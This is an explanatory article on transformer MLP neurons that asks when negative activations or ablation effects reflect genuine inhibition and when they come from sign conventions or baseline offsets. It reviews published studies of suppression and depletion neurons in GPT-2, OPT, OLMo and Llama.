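# Distinguishing inhibition from sign effects in transformer MLP neurons

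## How a transformer neuron computes and what would count as inhibition

A transformer is the type of neural network used in present-day language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers to compute, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The hidden units of the MLP are the transformer's neurons, and each layer has thousands of them.

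Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, often find a neuron that takes negative values, or one whose removal makes some word more likely. Either finding may mean that the neuron inhibits the word, much as some brain cells inhibit others. But a minus sign can also come from how training happened to orient the neuron's weights, or from a small constant value that the neuron has on nearly all text. Telling these cases apart requires looking first at the arithmetic of a single neuron.

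### The residual stream

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) follows earlier work by Elhage and colleagues in describing a transformer by its residual stream, a vector at each token position that passes through all the layers. A neuron "reads" from the stream by taking the dot product of that vector with its own weight vector. The result is large and positive when the two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The neuron "writes" by adding a vector to the stream. Nothing overwrites the stream, so a later unit can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding the opposite vector.

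After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *J-Space* writes this step as $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$, where $h$ is the stream and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. This gives the logits, one raw score per token, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged.

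Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each block reads it. The baseline transformer in *nGPT* (2024) uses a variant called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. This divisor depends on the size of the whole vector, so a large write in any direction shrinks everything else that the next block reads. A neuron can therefore lower a token's logit a little without writing against that token.

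### Plain and gated neurons

Older transformers, and some research models such as the Pythia family, use plain neurons. Write $x$ for the normalised stream. A plain neuron computes a weighted sum, its pre-activation, passes that through a curved function (the nonlinearity), and adds the result times a fixed output vector to the stream:

$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{stream} \leftarrow \text{stream} + a\,w_{\text{out}}$$

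The number $a$ is the neuron's activation. The output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ is a column of the down-projection matrix and doesn't change with the input. The input determines only how much of this vector the neuron adds, and with which sign.

Gated neurons have largely displaced plain ones. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted version is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use. (Google's Gemma models use a close relative, GeGLU, with GELU in place of SiLU.) A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, a gate value and an up value, and multiplies them after putting only the gate value through the nonlinearity:

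$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

As before, the neuron writes $a$ times a fixed output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) accordingly treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on the text.

The second equation allows large negative activations. In a plain neuron, the activation has no upper limit but has a lower limit just below zero. In a gated neuron, the up value passes through no nonlinearity, so when the gate value is strongly positive and the up value is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative and the neuron subtracts a large multiple of its output vector. A large negative activation is therefore normal in Llama, which has gated neurons, but would mean a bug in Pythia, which has plain ones.

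Names for the parts of an MLP neuron vary between papers and libraries. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, point out that the projection feeding the nonlinearity is called "up" in GPT-2-style models and "gate" in Llama-style ones, where "up" means the branch that bypasses the nonlinearity. Gerstner and Schütze call that bypassing branch "in". *nGPT* uses $u$ and $\nu$, with $\nu$ as the gate. The interpretability library TransformerLens labels the gate value "hook_pre", the up value "hook_pre_linear" and the final product "hook_post". So a statement that a gated neuron "is negative" may refer to the gate value, that value after SiLU, the up value or the product, and these can differ in sign on the same token.

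### The shape of the curves

The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, is $\max(x, 0)$. It passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, replaced it with $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. They derived GELU as the average output of a random switch that keeps the input with probability $\Phi(x)$ and otherwise outputs zero. SiLU, which many papers call Swish, uses the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ in place of $\Phi(x)$, giving $x\,\sigma(x)$. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it for agents that play Tetris and Atari games.

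Far from zero, all three functions nearly agree. Just below zero they do not:

| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.241 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.128 | −0.278 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −5 | 0 | about 0 | −0.033 |

*GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) finds GELU's minimum, about −0.17 at an input near −0.75, by setting the derivative to zero. Elfwing and colleagues give SiLU's minimum as about −0.28 at an input near −1.28. As the input falls below these points, both functions rise towards zero but stay negative. In SiLU's formula, $x\sigma(x)$, the size of $x$ grows only linearly as the input falls, while $\sigma(x)$ shrinks exponentially. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses this to prove that SiLU is negative for every negative input and tends to zero as the input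 goes to $-\infty$.

Lowering a neuron's pre-activation can raise its activation. For example, if an earlier unit drives a plain GELU neuron's pre-activation from −0.75 to −3, the activation rises from −0.17 to −0.004. In a gated neuron, the direction of the change depends on the sign of the up value. Lowering the gate value from −1.28 to −5 raises the activation if the up value is positive and lowers it if the up value is negative. In a ReLU neuron, lowering the pre-activation never raises the activation, and once the pre-activation is below zero, lowering it further changes nothing.

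These negative values are small. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) shows that storing GELU outputs as 8-bit integers over a range of −50 to 50 rounds every negative value to zero, while a range of −10 to 10 preserves only two distinct negative levels. Kong and colleagues argue that the habit of ignoring negative values comes from ReLU networks, where the negative side was inactive, and that interpretability work carried it over to models where this is no longer true. Because a layer has thousands of neurons, their small contributions can add up.

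### Three things that go by the name of inhibition

An upstream unit may lower a neuron's pre-activation. For example, an attention block might write a vector that points against the neuron's input weights, so that the weighted sum is −2 instead of 1. This is the closest thing to inhibition between brain cells, where one cell makes another less likely to fire. The analogy is imperfect because the GELU curve has a dip, so lowering the pre-activation can raise the output. The output falls overall from 0.84 to −0.05 as the pre-activation drops from 1 to −2, but it rises over the part of the drop from −0.75 to −2.

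A closed gate can also block a neuron. If the gate value is far below zero, SiLU returns nearly zero, so the activation stays near zero whatever the up value is. This blocks the neuron whether it would have added or subtracted its output vector. The gate value has to be very negative to do this. At −3, SiLU still returns −0.14, so an up value of 10 gives an activation of −1.4, with the opposite sign from the one an open gate would have produced.

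A neuron's own output may also lower the pre-activation of a neuron in a higher layer or the logit of a token. People usually mean this by "suppression neuron". Gerstner and Schütze, summarising work by Gurnee and colleagues, use the term for a neuron whose output vector makes a specific set of tokens less likely. A neuron can do this while its own activation is large and positive, with its gate open and nothing upstream inhibiting it.

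These events can occur together or separately, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, an upstream unit that closes the gate of a suppression neuron raises the logit of the token the neuron was suppressing.

### Two sources of a minus sign

Against all of this stand two effects that put a negative number on the page without any inhibition behind it.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly a convention, because one can reverse the up weights and the output vector together without changing the model. The neuron adds the product of its activation and its output vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation times a vector pointing away from a token pushes towards that token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 of layer 28 promotes the name "John"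 both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. When its gate is open, this neuron has only negative activations, so it pushes in the direction opposite to its output vector. A negative activation alone therefore doesn't show that a neuron is inhibiting something.

The other is the baseline offset. Suppose a plain GELU neuron has a pre-activation of about −0.5 on ordinary text, which gives an activation of about −0.154, and its output vector raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 per unit of activation. The neuron then lowers that logit by about 0.31 at nearly every position. Setting its activation to zero raises the logit by the same amount, which makes it look as though the neuron was suppressing the word, even though it wasn't responding to anything in the text. A bias term that subtracted the same constant vector from the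 residual stream would have the same effect without the neuron.

Suppose a text about France drives that neuron's pre-activation down to −3, so that its activation becomes −0.004. The activation is still negative, so the neuron still lowers "Paris" very slightly compared with having no neuron there. But compared with the neuron's behaviour everywhere else, its response to the mention of France raises "Paris" by 0.30.

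### A working definition

These cases suggest the following definition. A neuron inhibits a target on a given input if its departure from its resting value causes the target to be lower than it would have been. The resting value, $a_0$, is the activation the neuron typically has on text that lacks whatever it responds to; it need not be zero. With $T$ for the target and $a(x)$ for the neuron's actual activation on input $x$, the condition is

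$$T\big(x;\, a = a(x)\big) < T\big(x;\, a = a_0\big)$$

A neuron inhibits a target if returning its activation $a(x)$ to the resting value $a_0$, with the input unchanged, would raise the target. If the target is a token's logit, and we ignore the final normalisation and any reaction by later layers, this condition reduces to $(a(x) - a_0)(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u) < 0$, where $u$ is the token's unembedding direction. The condition depends on whether the activation is above or below rest and whether the output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ points towards or away from $u$, not on the activation's own sign.

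Without the resting value, the imaginary "Paris" neuron would count as inhibiting "Paris" on every text, which would make the term uninformative. The definition also needs a named target, because any output vector points towards some tokens and away from others. For example, a write that lowers the "Paris" logit may raise the "London" logit. Calling a neuron "inhibitory" is therefore incomplete without saying what it inhibits. The best target is often the difference between two logits, since lowering all logits equally does not change the prediction. If the target is a later neuron, the definition must specify either its pre-activation or its activation, because the two can move in opposite directions in the dip of the activation function.

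The definition does not distinguish inhibiting a token from ceasing to promote it. Suppose a neuron's activation is normally high, which favours some token, and on a certain input the activation falls to near zero. The token's logit drops, so the neuron counts as inhibiting the token, although one could equally say that it has stopped promoting it. The effect on the token is probably the same under either description. The definition also leaves open what made the activation fall.

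### Ablation and patching

Finding out what a value "would have been" requires an experiment, and researchers mostly use two kinds. In an ablation, they replace a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the input (zero, the neuron's average, or its value on some unrelated text; the choice matters a good deal) and measure what changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each forward pass. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. This measures how much the model as a whole depends on its weak activations. Because the experiment didn't measure the effect on a specific target, it can't show whether any one of those neurons was inhibiting anything. An ablation can also remove only part of a neuron's activity.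 Kong and colleagues replaced a pre-activation $a$ with $\max(a, 0)$, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with a value that carries information from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example one asking for the capital of France and one asking for the capital of Italy, copies the neuron's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. The second run's input is otherwise unchanged, so any change in the logits comes from the patched activation.

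### Why it matters for describing and editing neurons

Descriptions of what a neuron does usually start from the texts on which its activation is highest, but for gated neurons this can miss the interpretable behavior. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) gives the example of neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output vector closely matches the token "again", and its two sets of input weights point the opposite way. When the gate and up values were both positive, the activation was positive, but Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in the texts. The strongest of these activations fell on the word "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". The interpretable cases, about 17% of the total, were those where both values were negative. The two minus signs then cancel and the neuron adds "again", often where "again" fits the text, such as just after "once". A list of the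 neuron's largest positive activations that ignored how the signs combined would have left these cases out.

For this reason, some researchers now describe each sign of a neuron's activation separately. inneratom-ai (2026) calls each sign a neuron pole in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of poles have one main function. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from both ends of its activation range, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. But even if a pole's label accurately describes the texts, it does not show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a word in them. For example, the automated description of the "John" neuron does not mention "John".

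Mistakes matter more when someone edits the model. Shone and Dunlap steer a model's behaviour by adding neurons' output vectors to the stream, and report that this works about as well as trained steering methods. Someone who did this with the "John" neuron and took its output vector at face value would steer the model away from "John". Deleting a neuron can also have unintended effects. An engineer might zero a neuron because they believe it suppresses an unwanted word, when the apparent suppression is a baseline offset. The edit would then make that word slightly more likely on every text, and would also remove whatever the neuron did on the few texts it responded to.

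## The case that neurons suppress what they detect

Researchers who think that neurons really inhibit start from the fact that a transformer can remove something from its residual stream only by writing the opposite vector. Over dozens of layers, the stream accumulates information that is useful at first but later interferes, such as an early guess at the next word that later evidence has ruled out. If removing this information improves prediction, training should produce neurons that detect a direction in the stream and write against it. In a 2022 footnote that Gerstner and Schütze quote, Elhage and colleagues wrote that input and output weights that point in opposite directions "may also be mechanisms for conditionally deleting information". Later work found many neurons with weights like these, and many others whose output vectors point away from a recognisable set of words.

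### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied replications of GPT-2 in two sizes, with five copies of each size that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron, they multiplied the output vector by the unembedding matrix. The product, $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, has one entry per vocabulary token, which is roughly the amount that one unit of activation adds to that token's logit.

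They then sorted neurons by the shape of this distribution. Write $z$ for the entries, $\mu$ for their mean and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,(z-\mu)^3}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,(z-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from all the others (a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3), and skew is positive if those tokens lie above the rest and negative if they lie below. A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew because it raises a small set of tokens and leaves the rest about where they were. A suppression neuron also has high kurtosis, but its skew is negative because it lowers a small set of tokens. A partition neuron raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the other, so it has high variance.

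In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a neuron that lowers 300 tokens, all years, by one unit each and leaves the rest unchanged has a skew of about −12.8 and a kurtosis of about 165. If it raised the years instead, the skew would be +12.8 and the kurtosis the same. A neuron that raised half the vocabulary by 0.5 and lowered the other half by 0.5 would have no skew and a kurtosis of 1, but about 42 times the variance. Real cases are nearly as clear-cut. In one of the medium-sized models, Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron that raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, another that lowers tokens containing an opening parenthesis, and a third that raises tokens beginning with a space and lowers those that don't.

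The classes also appear at consistent depths in all five medium-sized copies. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the halfway point until the very end, where there is a sudden shift towards suppression neurons. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, which alone might have produced this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same result.

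Individual neurons recur much less reliably than the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in different copies that were active on the same text. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation with the other copies exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized model met this threshold. But almost all the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

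For plain neurons like GPT-2's, this is good evidence that suppression doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. A plain GELU neuron has large activations only on the positive side, so reversing its output vector can't be offset by a change elsewhere in the neuron. Negative skew therefore means that the neuron lowers its tokens whenever it is strongly active. The evidence is stronger in the last layer, because no later layer processes the neuron's output. Apart from the final normalisation, the neuron's effect on a logit is its activation times a fixed number. If that number is negative and the activation is well above its resting value, the neuron inhibits the token by the working definition.

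Surprisingly, suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain. They also note that a model often has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. They think these neurons, each with its own errors, act as an ensemble that gives a better calibrated estimate than any one of them would.

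Some arithmetic shows why training might favour this. Suppose a year comes next in 80% of contexts of some kind, but the earlier layers give it a probability of 95%. The average loss, counting only whether a year follows, is then 0.64. If a neuron lowers the logits of all years by about 1.6, the probability falls to 80% and the loss to 0.50. The neuron makes the prediction worse in the 80% of cases where a year follows, and the gain comes entirely from the other 20%. So a suppression neuron's being active just before the word it suppresses doesn't count against inhibition, though it does mean that "removing wrong answers" is a poor description of what the neuron does.

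Gurnee and colleagues took these findings as a correction to an earlier conjecture by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts. They argue that late layers both promote and suppress concepts. Their evidence for suppression is weight products and a correlation with the next token, so the size of the effect on real text remains to be measured.

Evidence from a related method supports interpreting an output vector by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) split output vectors into components, each tied to its own set of tokens. Deleting a component cut the frequency of its tokens by 87% to 90% when the model had to express what the vector held. Deleting a different component of the same neuron raised that frequency by 14% to 24%. The vocabulary reading therefore reflects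 real structure in the weights, but one output vector can hold several such components, and a single figure for skew blends them.

### A neuron that turns an attention head off

The same study of GPT-2 contains a case closer to what a neuroscientist would call inhibition, where the target is another part of the network rather than a word. Attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, often put all their attention on the first token of the text. A head's attention weights must add up to one, but the first token adds little to its output. For the median head in the medium-sized model, the vector this token supplies is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that attends only to the first token is therefore effectively switched off, because it writes almost nothing.

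Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons whose output vectors would push a head into this state, and found neuron 3594 of layer 4, which acts on head 0 of the next layer. They tested it with path ablation, deleting the neuron's contribution from that head's input but from no other component's, and compared the result with the normal run. When the neuron's activation was positive, deleting its contribution lowered the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger. They give five more examples of neurons that turn heads off or on.

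This is direct evidence because the intervention changes only the path from the neuron to a specified target. The baseline is an activation of zero, which may differ slightly from the neuron's resting value, but the difference is small compared with a strong positive activation in a plain GELU neuron. However, the evidence covers only a handful of neurons in one model, and most claims of suppression are about directions or words in the residual stream.

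### Neurons that remove the token they detect

The neurons in the previous two groups have a known effect, but it may be unrelated to what they detect. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), a study of Meta's OPT models, describes neurons whose effect is related to what they detect. According to Gerstner and Schütze's summary, some neurons in the early layers detect a specific token and then suppress that same token, which works against repetition.

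Neurons that suppress the token they detect can help keep a network from predicting the current token again. The residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of the current token. In a model that uses the same matrix to embed and to score tokens, an unaltered stream would tend to favour the current token as the next one. English seldom repeats a word immediately, so some part of the network has to subtract that embedding.

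OPT is also the model family in which inhibition is easiest to establish. It uses ReLU, so a neuron that responds to only one token has an activation of exactly zero on all others. If the neuron activates on a token and its output vector points away from that token, its direct effect is unambiguously inhibition. Later layers could still undo this effect, and a neuron in an early layer has many layers after it.

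### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gated neurons are harder to classify because each reads two directions. Gerstner and Schütze try to do it from the weights alone, using the cosine of two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A gated neuron has a gate vector, an up vector and an output vector, which give three cosines. Reversing the up and output vectors together does not change the neuron's effect, so only the size of the cosine between gate and output matters. The reversal leaves the cosine between up and output unchanged, so its sign matters too.

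Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size is above 0.5. This gives six classes:

| Class | Cosine of up and output | Size of cosine of gate and output |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 |
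| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 |

Enrichment neurons add more of the direction they detect, while depletion neurons remove some of it. In the conditional classes, the gate reads something unrelated, which determines whether the neuron acts. A proportional change neuron writes along the direction its gate detects, but the amount and sign depend on its up value, which reads something else. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction that neither its gate nor its up vector reads. Gerstner and Schütze call neurons in every class except orthogonal output input manipulators.

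When a neuron's gate-output and up-output cosines are close to 0 or ±1, they usually determine the gate-up cosine. Neurons whose gate-up cosine doesn't match are labeled "atypical". For example, if the gate and up vectors are at right angles and the output vector lies halfway between them, both cosines with the output are 0.71. This is an atypical enrichment neuron, because in ordinary enrichment neurons the gate and up vectors read the same direction.

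A cosine cutoff of 0.5 is far above chance, since two random vectors in a stream with about 3,000 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.02 in size. The cutoff is still permissive, because at a cosine of −0.5 only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the up vector. The rest lies in directions that the neuron doesn't read through its up weights. Gerstner and Schütze found that real neurons almost never reach the ideal cases, much as Gurnee and colleagues had found a rough limit of ±0.8 in GPT-2.

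### Depleting the word "review"

Gerstner and Schütze explain the classes with a stream that represents "review" as the next word. Let $r$ be the direction for "review", of length one, and let $s$ be the amount of it in the normalised stream. Take an ideal depletion neuron whose gate and up vectors both equal $r$ and whose output vector is $-r$. The gate value and the up value are then both $s$, and the neuron adds

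$$-\,\mathrm{SiLU}(s)\,s\;r \;=\; -\,s^2\sigma(s)\;r$$

If the stream strongly favours "review", say with $s = 2$, the activation is $1.76 \times 2 = 3.52$, and the neuron subtracts 3.52 units of $r$. If nothing in the stream concerns "review", $s$ is zero and the neuron adds nothing. If we take $s = 0$ as the resting state, the neuron inhibits "review" under the working definition, because at $s = 2$ its activation is 3.52 above rest and its output vector points away from the word.

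If the stream already points away from "review", with $s = -1$, SiLU returns −0.27 and the up value is −1, so the minus signs cancel and the activation is 0.27. The neuron again subtracts $r$, pushing the stream further from "review". It therefore lowers "review" in both cases, but depletes what was there only in the first. Gerstner and Schütze point out the second case themselves.

In the conditional version, the gate reads a different direction, such as "a verb comes next". With a gate value of 2 and $s = 1$, the neuron subtracts 1.76 units of $r$. If $s = -1$ instead, it adds 1.76 units, because it is now depleting "minus review". When the gate value is negative, SiLU is negative too, and a conditional depletion neuron enriches. For example, with $s = 1$ and a gate value of −1.28, meaning that a verb is somewhat unlikely, the neuron adds 0.28 units of "review" to a stream that already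 contains it.

Depletion is therefore different from suppressing a word. Gerstner and Schütze describe a conditional depletion neuron in OLMo-7B, neuron 10900 of layer 29. Its gate and up vectors both respond when "these" is absent from the prediction and words like "today" or "nowadays" are present, and the neuron then promotes "these", as in "these days". It removes the direction "minus these", but from the logits alone it would look like a prediction neuron.

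Their actual "review" neuron, neuron 4737 of layer 28, is an enrichment neuron. It promotes "review" where the residual stream already favours it, such as on the line break after the description of an e-book. They chose these cases from prediction and suppression neurons, mostly taking the clearest example in each class. All of them are in the last few layers. They found depletion neurons harder to interpret than enrichment neurons.

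### Where the classes lie

Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models with gated neurons, ranging from half a billion to nine billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine similarity between a neuron's up and output vectors is positive in the early layers and negative in the late ones.

This regularity doesn't mean that late layers consist of depletion neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they treat as representative, a quarter of all neurons are input manipulators, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons, so the enrichment, depletion, conditional depletion and proportional change classes together make up less than 5% of the model's neurons. The late-layer pattern arises partly because the whole population shifts to slightly negative cosines, and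 partly because a small separate group close to the depletion type appears in the last three layers. Some other models, including OLMo, also have a group of conditional depletion neurons in the middle layers.

Older models have a different layout. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights lie mostly in the first quarter of the network, and OPT's token-removing neurons are also early. Gerstner and Schütze attribute the difference to gating. This layout complicates any single account of suppression, because the GPT-2 neurons that suppress a set of words are at the end of the network and so overlap little with the neurons that have opposing weights. Both kinds gather in the late layers only in gated models.

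### Residual sharpening

The turn to depletion in late layers may reflect the four stages of processing that *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2024) proposes for language models: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. In the last stage, as Gerstner and Schütze describe it, the model removes attributes from the residual stream that it doesn't directly need to predict the next token. They propose that conditional enrichment neurons carry out feature engineering in the early and middle layers, and that depletion neurons carry out residual sharpening at the end.

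They measured the angle between weight vectors in each layer. They infer the link to the stages from the two patterns occurring at similar depths, and present it as a hypothesis to test with ablation experiments. Gurnee and colleagues arrived at a similar picture through a different analysis of weights, in which the model first makes positive predictions and suppression neurons at the end then sharpen or calibrate the distribution.

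Sharpening a prediction can conflict with calibrating it, however. A neuron makes a prediction sharper by lowering the runners-up and flatter by lowering the leading candidate. The neuron in the example about years lowered the leading candidate, and a suppression neuron that is most active when its own tokens come next will often do the same. A likely next token is also not an attribute that the model no longer needs. GPT-2's suppression neurons therefore fit the idea of calibration better than the idea of clearing out the stream, and evidence about them gives little support to the claim that depletion neurons clear it.

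Gerstner and Schütze have since returned to the subject with AlQuabeh and Inui in *Weakening Neurons* (2026). According to Oh, Ahn and Yu in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), that work sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones by comparing the cosine between each neuron's input and output vectors with the cosines of mismatched pairs. Gerstner et al. attribute "outsize influence" to the weakening neurons in their subtitle. Influence alone wouldn't show that these neurons suppress what they detect, because ablating a neuron that is active on most text can do a lot of damage whether the neuron was removing something or supplying a constant that later layers relied on.

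### Opposed weights on real text

Oh and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for suppression. They trained plain GELU models of three sizes, up to 405 million parameters, and compared each neuron's output vector with the direction the neuron responds to on actual inputs. They found that direction by taking the gradient of the activation with respect to the stream, which is the direction of change that raises the activation fastest, and averaging it over many positions. The inner product of this average with the output vector is negative if the neuron's output opposes the direction that activates it.

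In the largest models, it was negative for 83.2% of neurons, compared with half at the start of training, and for 98.5% of the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer. This standard is looser than Gerstner and Schütze's, since any angle above 90 degrees counts, but a split this lopsided can't come from chance orientation.

Using a gradient also deals with part of the baseline problem. A gradient measures how the neuron's write changes when its input changes, so a constant contribution drops out. If the stream moves a small step along the direction that drives the neuron, the neuron writes more, and the extra write pushes the stream back. For most of these neurons, this negative feedback holds on average over real text.

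Several further experiments point to training as the cause of the opposition. Oh and colleagues shuffled the pairing of input and output vectors 999 times, leaving the vectors themselves unchanged. Every trained model was more symmetric in its updates than any of its shuffled versions, which suggests that the pairing itself is learned. The opposition appears within the first few percent of training, but it doesn't form in the strongest neurons if the words in the training text are in random order. When they shuffled the output vectors partway through training and then resumed it, the output vectors turned to fit their new neurons, while the input vectors barely moved.

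In that last experiment, however, the loss recovered nine tenths of its gap before the output vectors were halfway to their final values. After the three earlier shuffles, the loss returned fully to normal even though the vectors had regained a cosine of only about one half with their originals. So training reliably builds the opposed pairs, but a model can reach the same loss with a different arrangement.

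Most of this opposition hardly changes the logits. About seven neurons in ten write against their own input direction and are read by later layers, but move the logits by no more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. One neuron in twelve moves them by more than that, and five in six of these are in the last quarter of the network. If the larger group inhibits anything, it is mostly the activity of later neurons. Four layers after the neuron, its contribution keeps three fifths of the strength expected from the residual path alone, and after twelve layers it keeps a fifth.

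Oh and colleagues also reversed the output vectors of the opposed neurons, and the model's output moved towards common words. The sign clearly affects the output, but reversing a vector removes the suppression and then adds the same amount in the opposite direction. This is twice the change that deletion would make, so the result can't show what the neurons had been suppressing. Oh and colleagues leave open why training makes a layer's strongest neurons oppose their own inputs.

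### What a negative cosine leaves open

The main objection to the evidence from weights is that a negative cosine describes only what a neuron could do. A depletion neuron for "review" depletes "review" only on texts where the stream contains it. Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons without running the model on any text, so their classification can't show how often that happens. The normalised stream also represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A neuron may respond to a "review" component that is present only because an unrelated concept points in a partly similar direction.

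Part of this objection is easy to answer. If the target is the amount of the up direction in the stream, it follows from the arithmetic that a neuron with a negative cosine lowers it whenever its activation is above rest. But this alone shows little. The change matters only if something later in the model reads that direction, and a cosine ignores lengths, so it can't distinguish a neuron that removes the whole "review" component from one that removes a thousandth of it. The census by Oh and colleagues is the best evidence that later layers do read these writes, but it covers models much smaller than those in general use.

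In GPT-2, almost all the neurons with a very high activation frequency have nearly opposite input and output weights. Gurnee and colleagues list this link among the things they don't understand. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that the more negative the cosine between a neuron's up and output weights, the more often its gate value is above zero. This could support the case for depletion, since a depletion neuron behaves as its class name implies when its gate is open. But a neuron that is active on nearly every token has a resting value well away from zero, so much of what looks like suppression may be a constant.

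A gated neuron's effect also depends on which signs its gate and up values take on real text. The "again" neuron of OLMo-7B is a depletion neuron by its weights, but in some contexts it adds to the word it would be expected to remove. Oh and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the first layers of OLMo-1B, where the neurons appear to amplify what they read when judged by weights alone, but measurements on real inputs give the opposite sign. A gate that is closed most of the time has a slightly negative average after SiLU, which reverses the neuron's average response to its up direction. OLMo-1B is one of the 12 models in which Gerstner and Schütze found positive cosines in the early layers, and in those layers of OLMo-1B, at least, a neuron classed as enriching by its weights may be depleting on most text.

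## The case that a neuron's sign is only a direction of writing

Researchers who doubt that negative activations indicate inhibition point out that an activation only multiplies an output vector, and later layers receive only the product. In a gated neuron, the same product can come from a positive number and one vector, or from a negative number and the opposite vector. Signs can't be swapped this way in a plain neuron, but a plain GELU neuron's activation never falls below −0.17, and interpretability researchers have often treated its negative values as zero. On this view, a large negative activation shows only which direction the neuron is writing in, a small one is negligible, and neither is evidence that the neuron inhibits anything.

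### Reversing a gated neuron

Multiply a gated neuron's up weights and output vector by −1. The gate value depends on neither of them, so it stays the same. The up value and the output vector both change sign, and the two minus signs cancel:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

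This holds for every $x$, so the reversed neuron adds the same vector as the original on every token. For example, with a gate value of 2 and an up value of −3, the original neuron's activation is 1.76 × (−3), or about −5.3, so it adds −5.3 times $w_{\text{out}}$. The reversed neuron has an activation of 5.3 and an output vector of $-w_{\text{out}}$, so it adds the same vector. Someone who recorded only activations would call the original strongly negative and the reversed neuron strongly positive.

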